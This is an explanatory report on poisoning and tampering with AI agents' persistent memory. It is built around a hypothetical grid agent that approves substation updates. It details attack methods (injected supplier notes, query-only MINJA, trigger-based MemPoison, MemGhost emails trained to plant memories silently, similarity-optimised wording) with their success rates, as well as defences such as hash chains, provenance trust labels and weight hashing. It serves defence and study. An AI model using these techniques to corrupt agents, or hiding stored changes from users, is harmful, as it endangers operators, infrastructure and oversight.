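# Detecting tampering with AI agents' memory and air-gapping critical AI operations against advanced persistent threats

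## What are an agent's memory and state, and who would tamper with them?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and uses tools such as files, email or code. Many agents also keep notes, summaries and searchable records between sessions, which affect what they do later. An attacker who alters these records can change the agent's actions without changing the model. For cases where the attacker may be a state, security researchers propose monitoring the agent's memory and the systems around it for signs of tampering, and running critical operations on computers with no connection to outside networks.

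Suppose an electricity grid operator uses an agent to review software updates before engineers install them on the computers that run its substations. When a vendor sends an update, the agent reads the changes, compares them with earlier releases, runs tests, and approves or holds the update. The agent writes to its memory 2,000 times a day. A person who spent one minute on each entry would need more than 33 hours to read a single day's entries. The approvals are the critical operation, because approved updates run on equipment that supplies power to homes and hospitals.

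The operator is hypothetical, but people who plan for state attackers already worry about this kind of agent. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft standard for protecting the most advanced AI developers, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues warn that outside code may contain inputs designed to compromise code review by language models.

### How information passes from one session to the next

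Within a session, the agent runs in a loop. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on checking agents' summaries, treats this as the normal design. The model reads its context, which contains the operator's standing instructions, the current request and the record of the work so far. It reasons about what to do next and issues a tool call, such as opening a file or running a test. The software appends the result to the context, and the loop starts again.

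The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay fixed during a session, so whatever the agent learns is lost when the session closes unless something stores it. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a bigger context window (the amount of text the model can read at once) does not change this, because nothing in the window automatically survives the session. Persistent memory is what the agent stores in one session and reads in later ones. Lin and colleagues list four ways an entry can be added: a user asks for it, the system summarises a conversation, the agent records something it observed, or another agent shares it. The grid agent might note that a certain vendor's installer always opens a temporary network port and that an engineer confirmed this was harmless.

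Getting the note back is a matter of resemblance. A common method uses a second model to turn every entry into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. When a new update arrives, the same model turns the request into a vector *q* and the store compares it with the vector *m* of each entry:

similarity = (*q* · *m*) / (|*q*| |*m*|)

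The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. The store returns the few entries with the highest scores, and the software places them in the context. The formula doesn't measure whether an entry is true or who wrote it, so a false note about the vendor's installer scores as high as an accurate one if its wording is equally close to the request. Some systems also search by keyword or follow links between records. Some searchable stores last only for one session, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) separates these short-term stores from long-term ones that carry over between sessions.

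On long tasks, many systems stop the agent as the context fills, often at 70 to 90 per cent of the window, and have a model write a summary that replaces the history. Engineers call this compaction. *RECAP* (2026) has the model write a handoff note for another agent, covering progress, key decisions, constraints, next steps and any data needed to continue. The new context holds only the original task, the note, and the latest action with its result, so even the previous summary is gone. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, rely on model-written summaries. In the paper's experiments on four models of 8 to 120 billion parameters, the length of the summary barely depended on the length of the input. The summary therefore keeps a smaller share of a longer review.

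Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) argue in *Beyond Compaction* that nobody can detect errors in a summary from the compacted context alone, and that prose summaries destroy provenance, the record of where a statement came from and what supports it. They are promoting a rival method that deletes old material by fixed rules, so they have a reason to emphasize the faults of summaries. But Lin and colleagues separately report a similar problem with stored notes. In their experiment, a user makes a claim in one session and researchers test the agent in a fresh one. The notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had, and the agents relied on the claim less after the researchers edited the notes. In the grid agent, "the vendor says this driver is safe, tests pending" could become "this driver is safe" with no attacker involved. Anyone looking for tampering has to distinguish it from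 this ordinary drift.

### The layers of state

An agent's state is everything that determines its next action: its instructions, current context, persistent memory, model weights, and the software and hardware it runs on. An attacker could alter other parts of this state as well as memory.

| Layer | In the grid agent | What an attacker could achieve by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Note files | Review rules and known vendor quirks, loaded at the start of each session | Affect every later review with a single altered line |
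| Searchable records | Past findings, fetched by similarity | Plant an entry that stays dormant until a matching update arrives, and leaves other reviews alone |
| Summaries | A condensed account of a review in progress | Drop a warning, or turn a doubt into a settled fact, after the original text has left the context |
| Model weights | The numbers behind the model's judgement | Make the model approve any update that carries a chosen marker, while its memory stays clean |
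| Host software | Operating system, agent program, tools and add-ons, and the files that hold the standing instructions | Feed the model false text, or swap its verdict after it has reached one |
| Hardware | Processors, memory chips and their built-in code | Undermine the checks that software performs, and possibly survive a full reinstallation |

An attacker may be able to tamper with the notes, records and summaries in the upper rows just by getting the agent to read and store a piece of text. This is the usual route for memory poisoning, which means putting false facts or instructions into persistent memory to influence later sessions. Changing the weights or hardware in the lower rows generally takes a break-in, an insider or a compromised supplier.

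Add-ons can make host software easy to tamper with, even though it seems like it should be one of the harder targets. FDD (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, cites an analysis by the security firm Koi.ai of ClawHub, an open marketplace for agent "skills", which are small packages that give an agent new abilities. The firm found 824 malicious skills out of roughly 10,700, about one in thirteen. They opened backdoors that gave their makers access to everything the agent could reach. A grid operator would presumably vet add-ons more carefully than a hobbyist, but the figure shows how easily an attacker can compromise the software beneath an agent's memory when nobody checks.

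The layers also overlap. A skill may start as a lesson the agent draws from several past tasks. The system stores it as text, like any fact, and later loads it as a procedure to follow. Some systems also save the model's internal calculations on a passage so the model doesn't have to process it again. Lin and colleagues report a study in which an agent working from this saved state sometimes made different decisions from one that recomputed the state from the same visible text. An auditor who reads every word of the grid agent's notes may therefore still miss part of what influences its approvals.

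Memory is attractive to attackers because a single change can keep affecting an agent's behaviour. In *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, an April 2026 interview in Help Net Security, Cisco security researcher Idan Habler calls agent memory a "persistent control surface". He means that an attacker alters what the model will later accept as legitimate context, and the alteration can then spread to other users and agents. Lin and colleagues add that a cluster of slightly biased entries can shift an agent's behaviour well before any single entry looks bad enough to trigger a safety filter. A patient attacker could add such entries one at a time over a year.

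### Who would take that much trouble

An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a skilled, well-funded attacker, often a state, that pursues a chosen target over months or years. According to the standard definition, in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *advanced persistent threat*, an APT aims to steal information, undermine a mission or organisation, or get into position to do either later. It combines digital, physical and deceptive methods, returns repeatedly, and adapts to the defenders' actions.

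An opportunistic criminal, by contrast, looks for any poorly secured system and usually moves on if he can't get in. If he got into the grid agent's host, he would probably want a ransom or passwords to sell, and might never notice that the agent had a memory worth altering.

The American research organisation RAND (2024) sorted attacks on AI developers into five classes by the resources behind them, and defined five security levels to match. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reuses these classes. In rough numbers, a professional opportunist is one capable person who spends several weeks and up to $10,000 on an operation, with no existing access to the target. The top class is 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, who spend years and up to $1 billion. They can also use infrastructure and access that a state has built up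 over decades, and state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications.

Security Level 5 (SL5) is meant to withstand attackers of that top class, and Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard to defend against the same attackers. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* lists who the thousand might be: hackers, saboteurs, surveillance and logistics specialists, people skilled at manipulating staff, and human intelligence agents. A defence that inspects only the text entering the grid agent's memory would not stop most of these people.

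Even the most capable states mount only a handful of operations on this scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the next class down as 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million, and they estimate that the leading states can each run more than 100 such operations annually. Most utilities are probably more likely to face this second class of attacker, which is still far more capable than an opportunist. RAND cites a US government assessment that several foreign agencies can already penetrate and disrupt American critical infrastructure.

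The budgets also overstate the cost of attacking an additional target, because a state builds its tools and access once and uses them many times. Known cases are a poor guide as well, because most APTs persist for years before anyone discovers them, according to RAND, and national security experts told its researchers that the great majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The top of the scale therefore relies more on expert judgement than on counted incidents, and the experts RAND consulted disagreed more about what the strongest attackers can do than about what weaker ones can.

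RAND's 2024 study dealt only with the theft of model weights. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, written later by the study's lead author, Sella Nevo, names malicious modification and sabotage alongside theft. Thiergart and colleagues likewise set out to protect the integrity and availability of AI systems as well as their secrecy. This wider list of threats matters more for the grid operator. A thief could copy the agent's records to learn which substations run software with known flaws. A saboteur would want to get one harmful update approved. An attacker seeking long-term access, the last aim in the NIST definition, might plant an entry that makes the agent trust a particular supplier, and wait for a crisis in which to use it.

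AI now does much of the work of intrusion. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, report that a group Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about thirty organisations in 2025, with AI agents carrying out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, could complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion without human help, though only on small and weakly defended networks.

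Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect the cost of sophisticated attacks to fall as a result, because the supply of skilled people has been the main limit. Criminal groups could carry out operations that once required a state, and preparation that took months could become shorter. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, regards the latest models' cyber abilities as the continuation of a long trend, which gives little reason to expect a pause. The number of people needed for an attack is therefore likely to drop, so RAND's headcounts and budgets are best read as a measure of what an attacker can accomplish.

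### Three terms for the defences

An air gap is the absence of any network connection, wired or wireless, between a system and outside networks. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* explains that people still have to bring data in, typically by hand on removable media such as a USB drive. A segmented network is weaker because firewalls or intermediate servers separate it from other networks but leave a path that an attacker can reach. Anomaly detection flags entries or behaviour that differ from an expected pattern, such as a sudden run of notes in the grid agent's memory that all praise the same vendor.

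## How can an attacker change what an agent remembers?

An attacker can get a false entry into the grid agent's memory through a document the agent reads, through questions from an authorized user, or through a direct edit to the store. Each route needs more access than the one before. Recent research concentrates on documents and emails because an outsider can send those without access to the operator's systems.

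Suppose in March the agent reads the release notes for a substation controller. An attacker who has broken into the supplier's documentation site has added a sentence saying that later versions will contact a new licence server during installation and that this is normal. The sentence isn't a command, but the agent has standing instructions to keep useful facts about suppliers, so it stores the claim alongside about 2,000 other entries written that day.

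In June the attacker slips a modified update into the supplier's release channel. When the agent tests it, the installer connects to an address that no earlier version has used, which would normally be a reason to hold the update. But the review request resembles the stored note, so the software adds the note to the agent's context. The agent then treats the connection as a known quirk and approves the update. Once engineers install it, the attacker can use the supposed licence server to send any code to the substation computers.

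The false note removed only one obstacle, and the attacker still had to compromise the update itself. For the note to work, the agent had to save it, the store had to return it in June, and the agent had to rely on it. Published success rates measure different steps, so 98 per cent in one study can be a weaker result than 71 per cent in another.

### Documents and emails

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The attack normally ends when that content leaves the agent's context. If the agent has persistent memory, however, one successful write to it is enough to affect later sessions, and the stored text doesn't have to look like an instruction.

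*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) groups the ways an attacker can get content into an agent's memory by what causes the agent to save it. The agent may obey an explicit request to remember something, or it may follow a standing policy to keep whatever seems relevant, which is how the supplier's sentence was saved. Compaction can carry material from a long session into permanent storage, and some agents turn a finished task into a reusable procedure.

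The paper lists nine weaknesses that leave these channels open. Models can't reliably distinguish instructions from data or keep track of which source a statement came from. Policies on what to store are often vague, and once an agent decides to store an entry, usually nothing checks it before it is saved. An attacker can also pad a document to fill the context and trigger compaction while the malicious text is still there. If an agent refines a reusable procedure that contains a malicious step, every run that finishes without an error counts as confirmation, so later revisions build on that step.

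Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on two open-source personal agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. They placed malicious text in files, web pages, emails and similar material, inspected the agent's memory, and then asked a related question in a new session. The six classes of attack had very different results on the two agents. The last column counts only the cases in which the agent had stored the entry.

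| Attack | How it works | Stored (OpenClaw / Hermes) | Affected a later session once stored (OpenClaw / Hermes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | The text tells the agent to remember something | 18% / 43% | 44% / 86% |
| Conditional command | The text tells the agent to store something when the user next gives a common reply such as "yes" | 68% / 76% | 14% / 93% |
| Repetition before compaction | The same claim appears several times, so the summary treats it as important | 45% / 85% | 11% / 70% |
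| Plausible fact | A false statement fits the agent's policy on what to keep | 8% / 65% | 6% / 42% |
| False precedent | A made-up record describes a past task that supposedly went well | 32% / 73% | 12% / 35% |
| Planted procedure | A task leads the agent to save a malicious step as part of a skill | not applicable / 58% | not applicable / 62% |

Multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5 per cent on OpenClaw and 43 per cent on Hermes. The supplier's sentence belongs to the plausible-fact class, which succeeds least often on OpenClaw. It would work in about one in 200 attempts there, but in more than one in four on Hermes.

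The gap comes from the design of the agents, since both ran the same model. Hermes saves memories more readily and loads them into its instructions at the start of every session. In the setup Dash and colleagues tested, OpenClaw fetched memories only when the agent searched for them. Features that help an agent on long tasks therefore also make it easier to poison. The exact rates deserve less weight, because the researchers tried only one model and often labelled the malicious text as untrusted data, which probably made the attacks harder.

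In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) studied poisoning through emails and calendar invitations. In their main example, the attacker sends an email saying that a colleague's address has changed. The agent stores the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker. An attacker could use the same trick to replace the contact address for a supplier's security team in the grid agent's notes. The attacker would then be the one to answer if the agent wrote to ask whether a strange file was genuine.

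An attacker in this position can't see the store or the user's future requests, but can make a good guess at both. The method that Torres and colleagues describe starts from a public collection of emails, sorted by topic. The attacker picks the topic *T* nearest to the request that should set off the attack, and scores a draft *p* by its average similarity to the messages *q* in that topic:

score(*p*) = (1 / |*T*|) × Σ cos(E(*p*), E(*q*))

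Here E turns a text into a vector, and cos is the similarity measure that the memory store uses for retrieval. The attacker rewrites the draft until its score passes a threshold, keeping each new version only if it scores higher. This worked in the tests even though the attacker's E was a different model from the agents'. Update reviews follow a more regular pattern than office email, so the right wording would presumably be easier to guess.

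The researchers tested 16 scenarios on five memory designs and four models, after each agent had processed a simulated working week. On average, the agents stored the malicious content 98 per cent of the time and, when they later retrieved it, acted on it about 60 per cent of the time. The storage rate was high because most of these designs save nearly everything they receive. Only the two that transform content before saving it fell below 100 per cent. One of these, ExpeL, keeps records of past actions and treats them as examples rather than facts. It had the lowest rates of acting on false entries, down to 28 per cent with the weakest model.

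The wording also made a difference. Polite, factual messages worked about as well for leaking information as for corrupting the agent's answers, but they seldom persuaded an agent to exceed the user's limits, such as a rule against sending mail without review. A note explaining away a suspicious test result is therefore likely to work better on the grid agent than an instruction to skip the test.

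An attacker may also want to change the agent's memory without anyone noticing. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can send only one email and gets no feedback. The attack counts as successful only if the agent stores the false memory, reveals nothing about it in its reply to the user, and behaves differently in a later session because of it.

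For their attack, MemGhost, the researchers did the trial and error on a stand-in they built for a typical personal agent. They used it to train a separate model that writes the emails. An email earned a high reward if the stand-in stored the false memory without mentioning it. The reward for storage was five times as high if the memory went into a file that the agent loads in every session rather than into searchable records, which it might never retrieve. After training, the model could write an email for a new false memory in one attempt.

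In 56 cases kept out of training, when the agent checked mail in the background, MemGhost succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time against OpenClaw running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and 71.4 per cent against an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a user had asked the agent to check the mail, the rates were 75.0 and 48.2 per cent. Five simpler methods used well-known injection tricks to deliver a plain request to save the memory silently, and none ever succeeded against either model. MemGhost did better because of the preparation behind it, and a well-funded attacker can do a great deal of preparation.

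The test's design makes the attack look more effective than it is. Zhang and colleagues began with 200 cases, inserted each false memory directly into OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and kept the 108 in which the agent then misbehaved. The 87.5 per cent therefore measures only how often an email could plant a memory already known to make that same agent misbehave. This helps explain why OpenClaw looks so much weaker here than in the tests by Dash and colleagues, who also used a different model and did not train their attacks in this way.

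The researchers also assume that users see only the agent's replies. When they asked the agent to state what it had checked and done, full success fell to between 1.8 and 23.2 per cent, depending on the agent and model. The agents still stored the false memory in 34 to 95 per cent of cases, but in most of these the reply revealed it. This would help a grid operator only if somebody read the replies. Agents stored false memories about cybersecurity about as often as those on other subjects, but were less likely to act on them.

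### Questions to a shared agent

Many organisations give all their staff one agent with a shared memory so that everyone benefits from what it learns. Anyone with an account can therefore influence what the agent does for everyone else. At the grid operator, those people might include a contractor, or a spy using a contractor's password.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary user can change what an agent remembers by asking it questions. The attack, MINJA, targets agents that store each question along with the reasoning that answered it. When a similar question arrives, the agent receives the old records as worked examples and tends to copy their reasoning.

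In the hospital version, the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. He asks a harmless question about A and adds a claim that A's data is now stored under B. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning, and the system stores the whole exchange. The attacker then asks again with part of the claim removed, and the agent fills in the missing step from the records already in memory. After a few rounds, the question looks normal, but the stored reasoning still substitutes B for A. When a clinician later asks about A, the agent retrieves these records and may return the wrong prescription. On the grid, a contractor could use the same method to make the agent judge one controller by another's test results.

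Dong and colleagues tested three kinds of agent, for health records, online shopping and general questions. On average, they got the malicious reasoning into memory in 98.2 per cent of attempts, and it then corrupted the agents' responses to 76.8 per cent of later questions about the target. The second figure ranged from 57 per cent on one set of hospital records to 99 per cent on the shopping site. Performance on unrelated questions barely changed for the health and shopping agents, so staff would have had little reason to suspect anything.

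The memories were almost empty, though. The health agent began with four ordinary records and the others with none, and the researchers mixed 10 or 15 attack questions with only 30 to 50 harmless ones. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), a paper on health-record agents, objects that deployed systems accumulate many legitimate records, serve many kinds of user and retrieve varying numbers of memories. An attacker's few records would have to compete with the legitimate ones to be retrieved.

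MINJA's results partly support the objection. When the number of harmless questions rose from 25 to 100, success on one set of hospital records fell from 68.9 to 31.1 per cent. It fell only from 95.6 to 88.9 per cent on the other set and hardly changed on the shopping site. Dong and colleagues suspect that the questions in the first set were so short and alike that the malicious records no longer stood out. Reviews of routine updates may be just as uniform, but even the largest of these memories held far less than the grid agent writes in a day.

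MINJA also relies on the system storing the attack's reasoning intact. Many newer memory systems have a model pick out the important facts and rewrite them, which can drop part of an attack or split it across separate entries. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed to survive this process. It depends on a trigger, a short phrase in a later request that causes the store to return the dormant entry.

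The attack puts the phrase and the false claim in one statement that makes sense only as a whole, so the memory system tends to keep both. The phrase looks like the name of a person, place or organisation, because models usually copy names exactly when they rewrite a text. The researchers also tune the phrase so that texts containing it have vectors close to one another and far from those of ordinary entries. The memory system then retrieves the false entry only for requests that contain the phrase.

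The grid agent is more exposed to this kind of attack than a personal assistant is. An attacker who plans to tamper with an update can name a component after the phrase, and the agent will read it during the review. With a personal assistant, the attacker has to get the phrase into a future conversation.

MemPoison succeeded in 77 to 95 per cent of tests on three memory systems that select and rewrite what they store, with one false entry among 2,000 ordinary ones. MINJA succeeded in 1 to 26 per cent of the same tests. Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival to MINJA, and by default they allowed one entry in one turn of conversation, which may not suit MINJA because it works by repetition. Still, the comparison suggests that MINJA's original figures don't carry over to systems of this type. The store returned MemPoison's entry reliably even among 8,000 ordinary ones, but the grid agent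 writes that many in only four days. MemPoison's success rate stayed at 90 per cent or higher after forty further rounds of harmless conversation, during which the systems merged, updated and discarded memories.

The choice of model matters most when the agent stores a memory. On Hermes, where one model both decides what to store and answers questions, the attack succeeded 71 per cent of the time with GPT-5.4 but only 12 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6, which usually declined to store the false entry. When a separate memory system did the storing and Opus 4.6 only answered questions, the attack succeeded 88 per cent of the time. An operator that buys the most careful model available for its reviews could therefore lose much of the benefit if a cheaper model decides what to store.

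### Direct access to the store

Earlier research often assumed that the attacker could edit memory. AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, plants records that the memory store returns when a chosen trigger appears. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026), which presents an attack built from individually harmless tasks, points out that AgentPoison requires the attacker to insert or modify entries directly. Critics call this unrealistic, and they are right about an outsider who can only send email. Torres and colleagues go further and assume that nobody can tamper with the store from outside. Neither assumption holds for a state that can break into the host, recruit an administrator or plant a malicious add-on like those on ClawHub.

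An attacker with direct access to the memory store can add an entry without going through a model that might reject or reword it. Tests by Wang and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this helps, although they used a version of AgentPoison adapted to work through conversation. The attack succeeded 43 to 72 per cent of the time when the store kept text exactly as received, and at most 31 per cent when the memory system selected and rewrote it. Direct access also lets an attacker delete a true warning about a supplier, or backdate a false reassurance so that it seems to come from a quieter period. An attacker working through documents and questions can mostly just add entries, and has much less control over existing ones.

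Even so, a planted entry may have no effect. Of the 200 false memories that Zhang and colleagues inserted by hand, 92 failed to produce the intended behaviour. But these were first drafts, and a patient attacker could test and improve them on a copy of the agent.

A direct edit also bypasses the agent's normal process for changing data, so a cryptographic check may reveal it. The supplier's sentence would pass such a check because the agent recorded it in its own notes. Even an intruder with access to the store might therefore prefer to plant a document.

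### Use outside the laboratory

All of these success rates come from researchers attacking agents they had set up themselves. Some of the tests were close to real conditions. Zhang and colleagues sent messages through a working mail server to software that people use, and Wang and colleagues attacked Hermes through its normal chat window, but Torres and colleagues simulated the email and calendar tools. The results show what a capable attacker could do, but they don't measure how often anyone attempts such attacks.

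There is less public evidence that attackers have used these methods in practice. Dash and colleagues write that real incidents have exposed the risk in Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications. They cite the researcher Rehberger, Microsoft's Defender security team and Unit 42, the research group of security company Palo Alto Networks, for the three cases. They mention the cases only briefly and don't distinguish demonstrations by researchers from attacks with victims.

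Criminals have begun to manipulate deployed agents, but an attacker who can get what he wants in one conversation has little reason to plant a memory and wait. Torres and colleagues cite a June 2026 news report that hackers took over Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support chatbot into granting access. They use it to show that false information can steer an agent, and do not present it as a case of memory poisoning.

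Sellers have a more obvious motive to poison memories. In their shopping tests, Dong and colleagues tried to make the agent choose a different product from the one the customer had asked for, and with GPT-4o they succeeded almost every time. Companies that already pay for a high place in search results could profit from the same attack, even if they have no interest in sabotage.

A state preparing to disrupt a grid has time to wait, and RAND's experts noted that its operations rarely become public. Memory poisoning would make them even harder to uncover, because investigators looking into the June approval would find a routine decision that cited a note in the agent's own words.

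## Can cryptographic checks show that memory, weights and hardware are unaltered?

A cryptographic check can show whether data differs from an approved version. That helps against direct edits to the grid agent's memory, but catching the supplier's false sentence about a licence server requires a record of where the agent got the claim. Similar checks work on model weights, programs and hardware, but an attacker who controls a machine may also control the program that checks it.

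### Hashes, signatures and chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, and changing one character of a note changes about half of them. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. An operator who has the hash of an approved note can therefore check whether the note has changed by hashing it again and comparing the two values.

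An intruder who can edit a note can usually edit a hash stored beside it, so operators add a secret key. A message authentication code uses the same key to create and check the value, while a digital signature is created with a private key and can be checked by anyone with the matching public key. Without the private key, the intruder can't produce a valid signature for the altered note. The key therefore needs better protection than the notes. For accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, Thiergart and colleagues require a separate secure component for keys that the host computer can't read.

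Signing each note separately doesn't reveal that somebody has deleted one. A hash chain can, because each new value depends on the previous value as well as the new entry:

h_t = H(h_(t-1), entry_t)

H is the hash function, entry_t is record number *t*, and the chain starts from a fixed value h_0. In the example below, an intruder changes "failed" to "passed" in the middle entry of a three-entry log. The hash values are invented and much shorter than real ones.

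| *t* | Entry | Original h_t | h_t recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vendor A's installer opens a temporary port | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Vendor B's driver failed its test | a950 | e4b2 |
| 3 | Vendor C released version 4.2 | 03fd | 58a7 |

If the intruder leaves the old values in place, the check fails at entry 2. If he recalculates everything from entry 2 onwards, the chain is consistent again but ends in 58a7. The operator will notice only if it kept a copy of 03fd somewhere the intruder couldn't reach, such as a separate machine. The same copy would also reveal whether he had deleted entries from the end, because the shorter chain would still pass the check.

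An agent's memory also changes for legitimate reasons, since the system merges, updates and deletes notes. The chain should therefore record operations as well as text. In its guidance on securing agents' memory, Microsoft recommends logging every operation that creates, reads, updates or deletes an entry, along with the time, the source and the identity responsible. The operator can then replay the log and compare the result with the store. A note with no matching operation came from outside the approved write path. Storage is not an obstacle, since the grid agent's 2,000 daily writes would add only 64 kilobytes of SHA-256 values a day.

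These checks can show that the approved software wrote a note and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the note is true. The software signed the supplier's claim and added it to the chain like any other entry, so the signature is valid and the chain is intact in June.

### Recording where a note came from

Microsoft also recommends labelling each entry with its source, the identity behind it, the time and the model version. With such a label, the June review could show that the licence-server claim came from the supplier's website and that nobody at the grid operator had confirmed it.

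The label helps only if it stays with the claim. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways to "launder" untrusted content. An agent may summarise a web page in its own words, so the note looks like its own conclusion. A trusted tool may return text that an attacker supplied, as when the operator's ticket system repeats a message from outside. An attacker may plant the same claim in several places so the copies appear to confirm each other.

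Louck's answer, published in June 2026, is to decide what a memory may be used for when the system saves it, based on the channel it came through. A monitor outside the model assigns the label. Content from a user or an approved tool may support an action. The agent's own notes may inform its reasoning, and outside content may not authorise any consequential action. A note with several sources inherits the trust level of the least trusted one:

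trust(note) = min(trust(source_1), ..., trust(source_n))

Rewriting a web page therefore doesn't make it more trustworthy. The same rule covers tools. The monitor can't track what happens inside a tool, so it gives the tool's output the lowest trust level of any of its inputs.

Before a payment, a change of settings or a similar action, the monitor picks out the detail that matters for security, such as the payee. If that detail came from untrusted memory, at least two independent trusted sources must confirm the action or a person must authorise it. The authorisation works once and covers only that exact action, so an attacker can't reuse it or switch the payee afterwards.

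Louck tested the scheme on eight models from six vendors. Without a defence, direct attacks succeeded 84 per cent of the time and laundered ones 68 per cent. With the scheme, none of the 192 attempts at each type succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2 per cent. The scheme also worked when Louck added it to Mem0, a memory system in commercial use that rewrites what it stores.

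Louck designed the scheme and the benchmark, and built the versions of rival defences that did worse, so the comparison with those rivals deserves some caution. Four attacks published by other researchers provide better evidence. Louck's reproductions of them succeeded 38 per cent of the time against undefended agents and never against the scheme.

The scheme also keeps a hash chain of its decisions. When Louck removed the chain, attacks did not become more successful, because the chain only helps people work out afterwards what happened.

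### What the proofs cover

Louck also described the scheme in TLA+, a formal language for modelling systems as states and steps, and used a program to check every state the model could reach. The model had three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement for two confirming sources. In all 3,270 reachable states, no untrusted entry caused a consequential action without confirmation or authorisation. When Louck turned off the origin labels, the program found a violation. It also found a three-step attack on defences that judge a memory by its wording or by recorded links to its sources: store untrusted text, paraphrase it, then act on it.

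A real memory has far more than three slots. To extend the result, Louck had the program start from every state that met the safety conditions, including states the system could never reach, and check that no single step broke those conditions. Louck then argued by hand that the same reasoning holds for any number of entries and sessions. A fully machine-checked proof for memories of any size doesn't exist yet.

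The proof is also narrow because the model defines a safe action by the same rule it uses to permit one, so every permitted action is safe by definition. The proof shows that no sequence of writing, paraphrasing and confirming can get around that rule. A real system gets this protection only if it meets the model's assumptions.

The most important assumption is that the monitor always labels the origin correctly. The design also assumes that the attacker cannot break the cryptography or take over the channel through which people authorise actions. Louck tested attacks in which the attacker controlled some of the trusted sources. None succeeded with one source, but 67 per cent succeeded with two independent sources. Requiring a third confirmation brought the rate back to zero. If both sources belonged to the same organisation, the monitor counted them as one and blocked the attack. A state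 could plausibly compromise two separate organisations, especially if both use the same software supplier.

Louck treats another user's message as untrusted, but when all of an operator's staff share one agent, somebody has to decide whose statements carry authority. A spy with an authorised engineer's password would then have that engineer's authority.

The scheme also suits payments better than software reviews. A monitor can check whether a payee came from an untrusted note. But the grid agent's approval may contain only the name of the update, while the false note affects the judgement behind the approval. Louck's guarantee doesn't cover memories that only bias an answer, and Louck acknowledges that tracing which memory an agent used is hard. The operator could require confirmation whenever outside text had entered the agent's context, but every review involves text from a supplier, so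 every approval would need confirmation.

Even where the scheme fits well, it stops the agent from acting alone on unconfirmed outside information, including information that is true. If a supplier moves its downloads to a new address, the agent can't switch to it until two trusted sources or a person confirms the change. In the tests, the scheme allowed every confirmed legitimate action that an undefended agent would have taken, but it never automatically allowed a legitimate action that was unconfirmed. When Louck removed confirmation by trusted sources, the share of tasks completed fell from 96 to 77 per cent.

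Nobody has measured how often two independent sources are available in everyday work. Louck recommends a higher threshold for irreversible operations and human authorisation for the most serious ones. Substation updates would presumably be among the most serious, so an engineer would still have to authorise them.

### Weights in storage and in use

An operator can also hash the model's weights and compare the result with a value the developer has signed. A 240-gigabyte model (120 billion parameters at two bytes each) would take two minutes to hash at two gigabytes a second. A match shows that the file is the version the developer approved, but that version could still contain hidden behaviour from training.

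The check covers only the file. To run the model, the system copies the weights into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), where they may remain for weeks. An attacker may be able to alter them there with a technique called Rowhammer, in which a program accesses certain rows of memory cells so rapidly that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and flips some of their bits.

*GPUHammer* (2025) was the first paper to demonstrate a bit-flipping attack on NVIDIA GPUs with GDDR6 memory, which is used in workstation cards. Tom's Hardware, in *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system*, reports that a single flipped bit cut one model's accuracy from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

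One bit can do this much damage because of how computers store fractions. A common 16-bit format uses one bit *s* for the sign, five for an exponent *e* and ten for a fraction *f*:

value = (−1)^s × 2^(e−15) × (1 + f/1024)

A weight of 0.5 has *e* = 14, or 01110 in binary. If the first of those five bits flips, *e* becomes 30 and the weight becomes 32,768. A number that large can dominate the calculations that use it.

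A grid operator would probably notice a model that had started getting almost everything wrong. Researchers published three attacks in 2026 that are more dangerous because they use bit flips to take over the computer. The attacks corrupt the GPU's page tables, which determine which program can use which part of memory. In one of them, GPUBreach, an ordinary program gains access to the GPU's memory and then exploits flaws in NVIDIA's driver to take full control of the host (The Hacker News, 2026).

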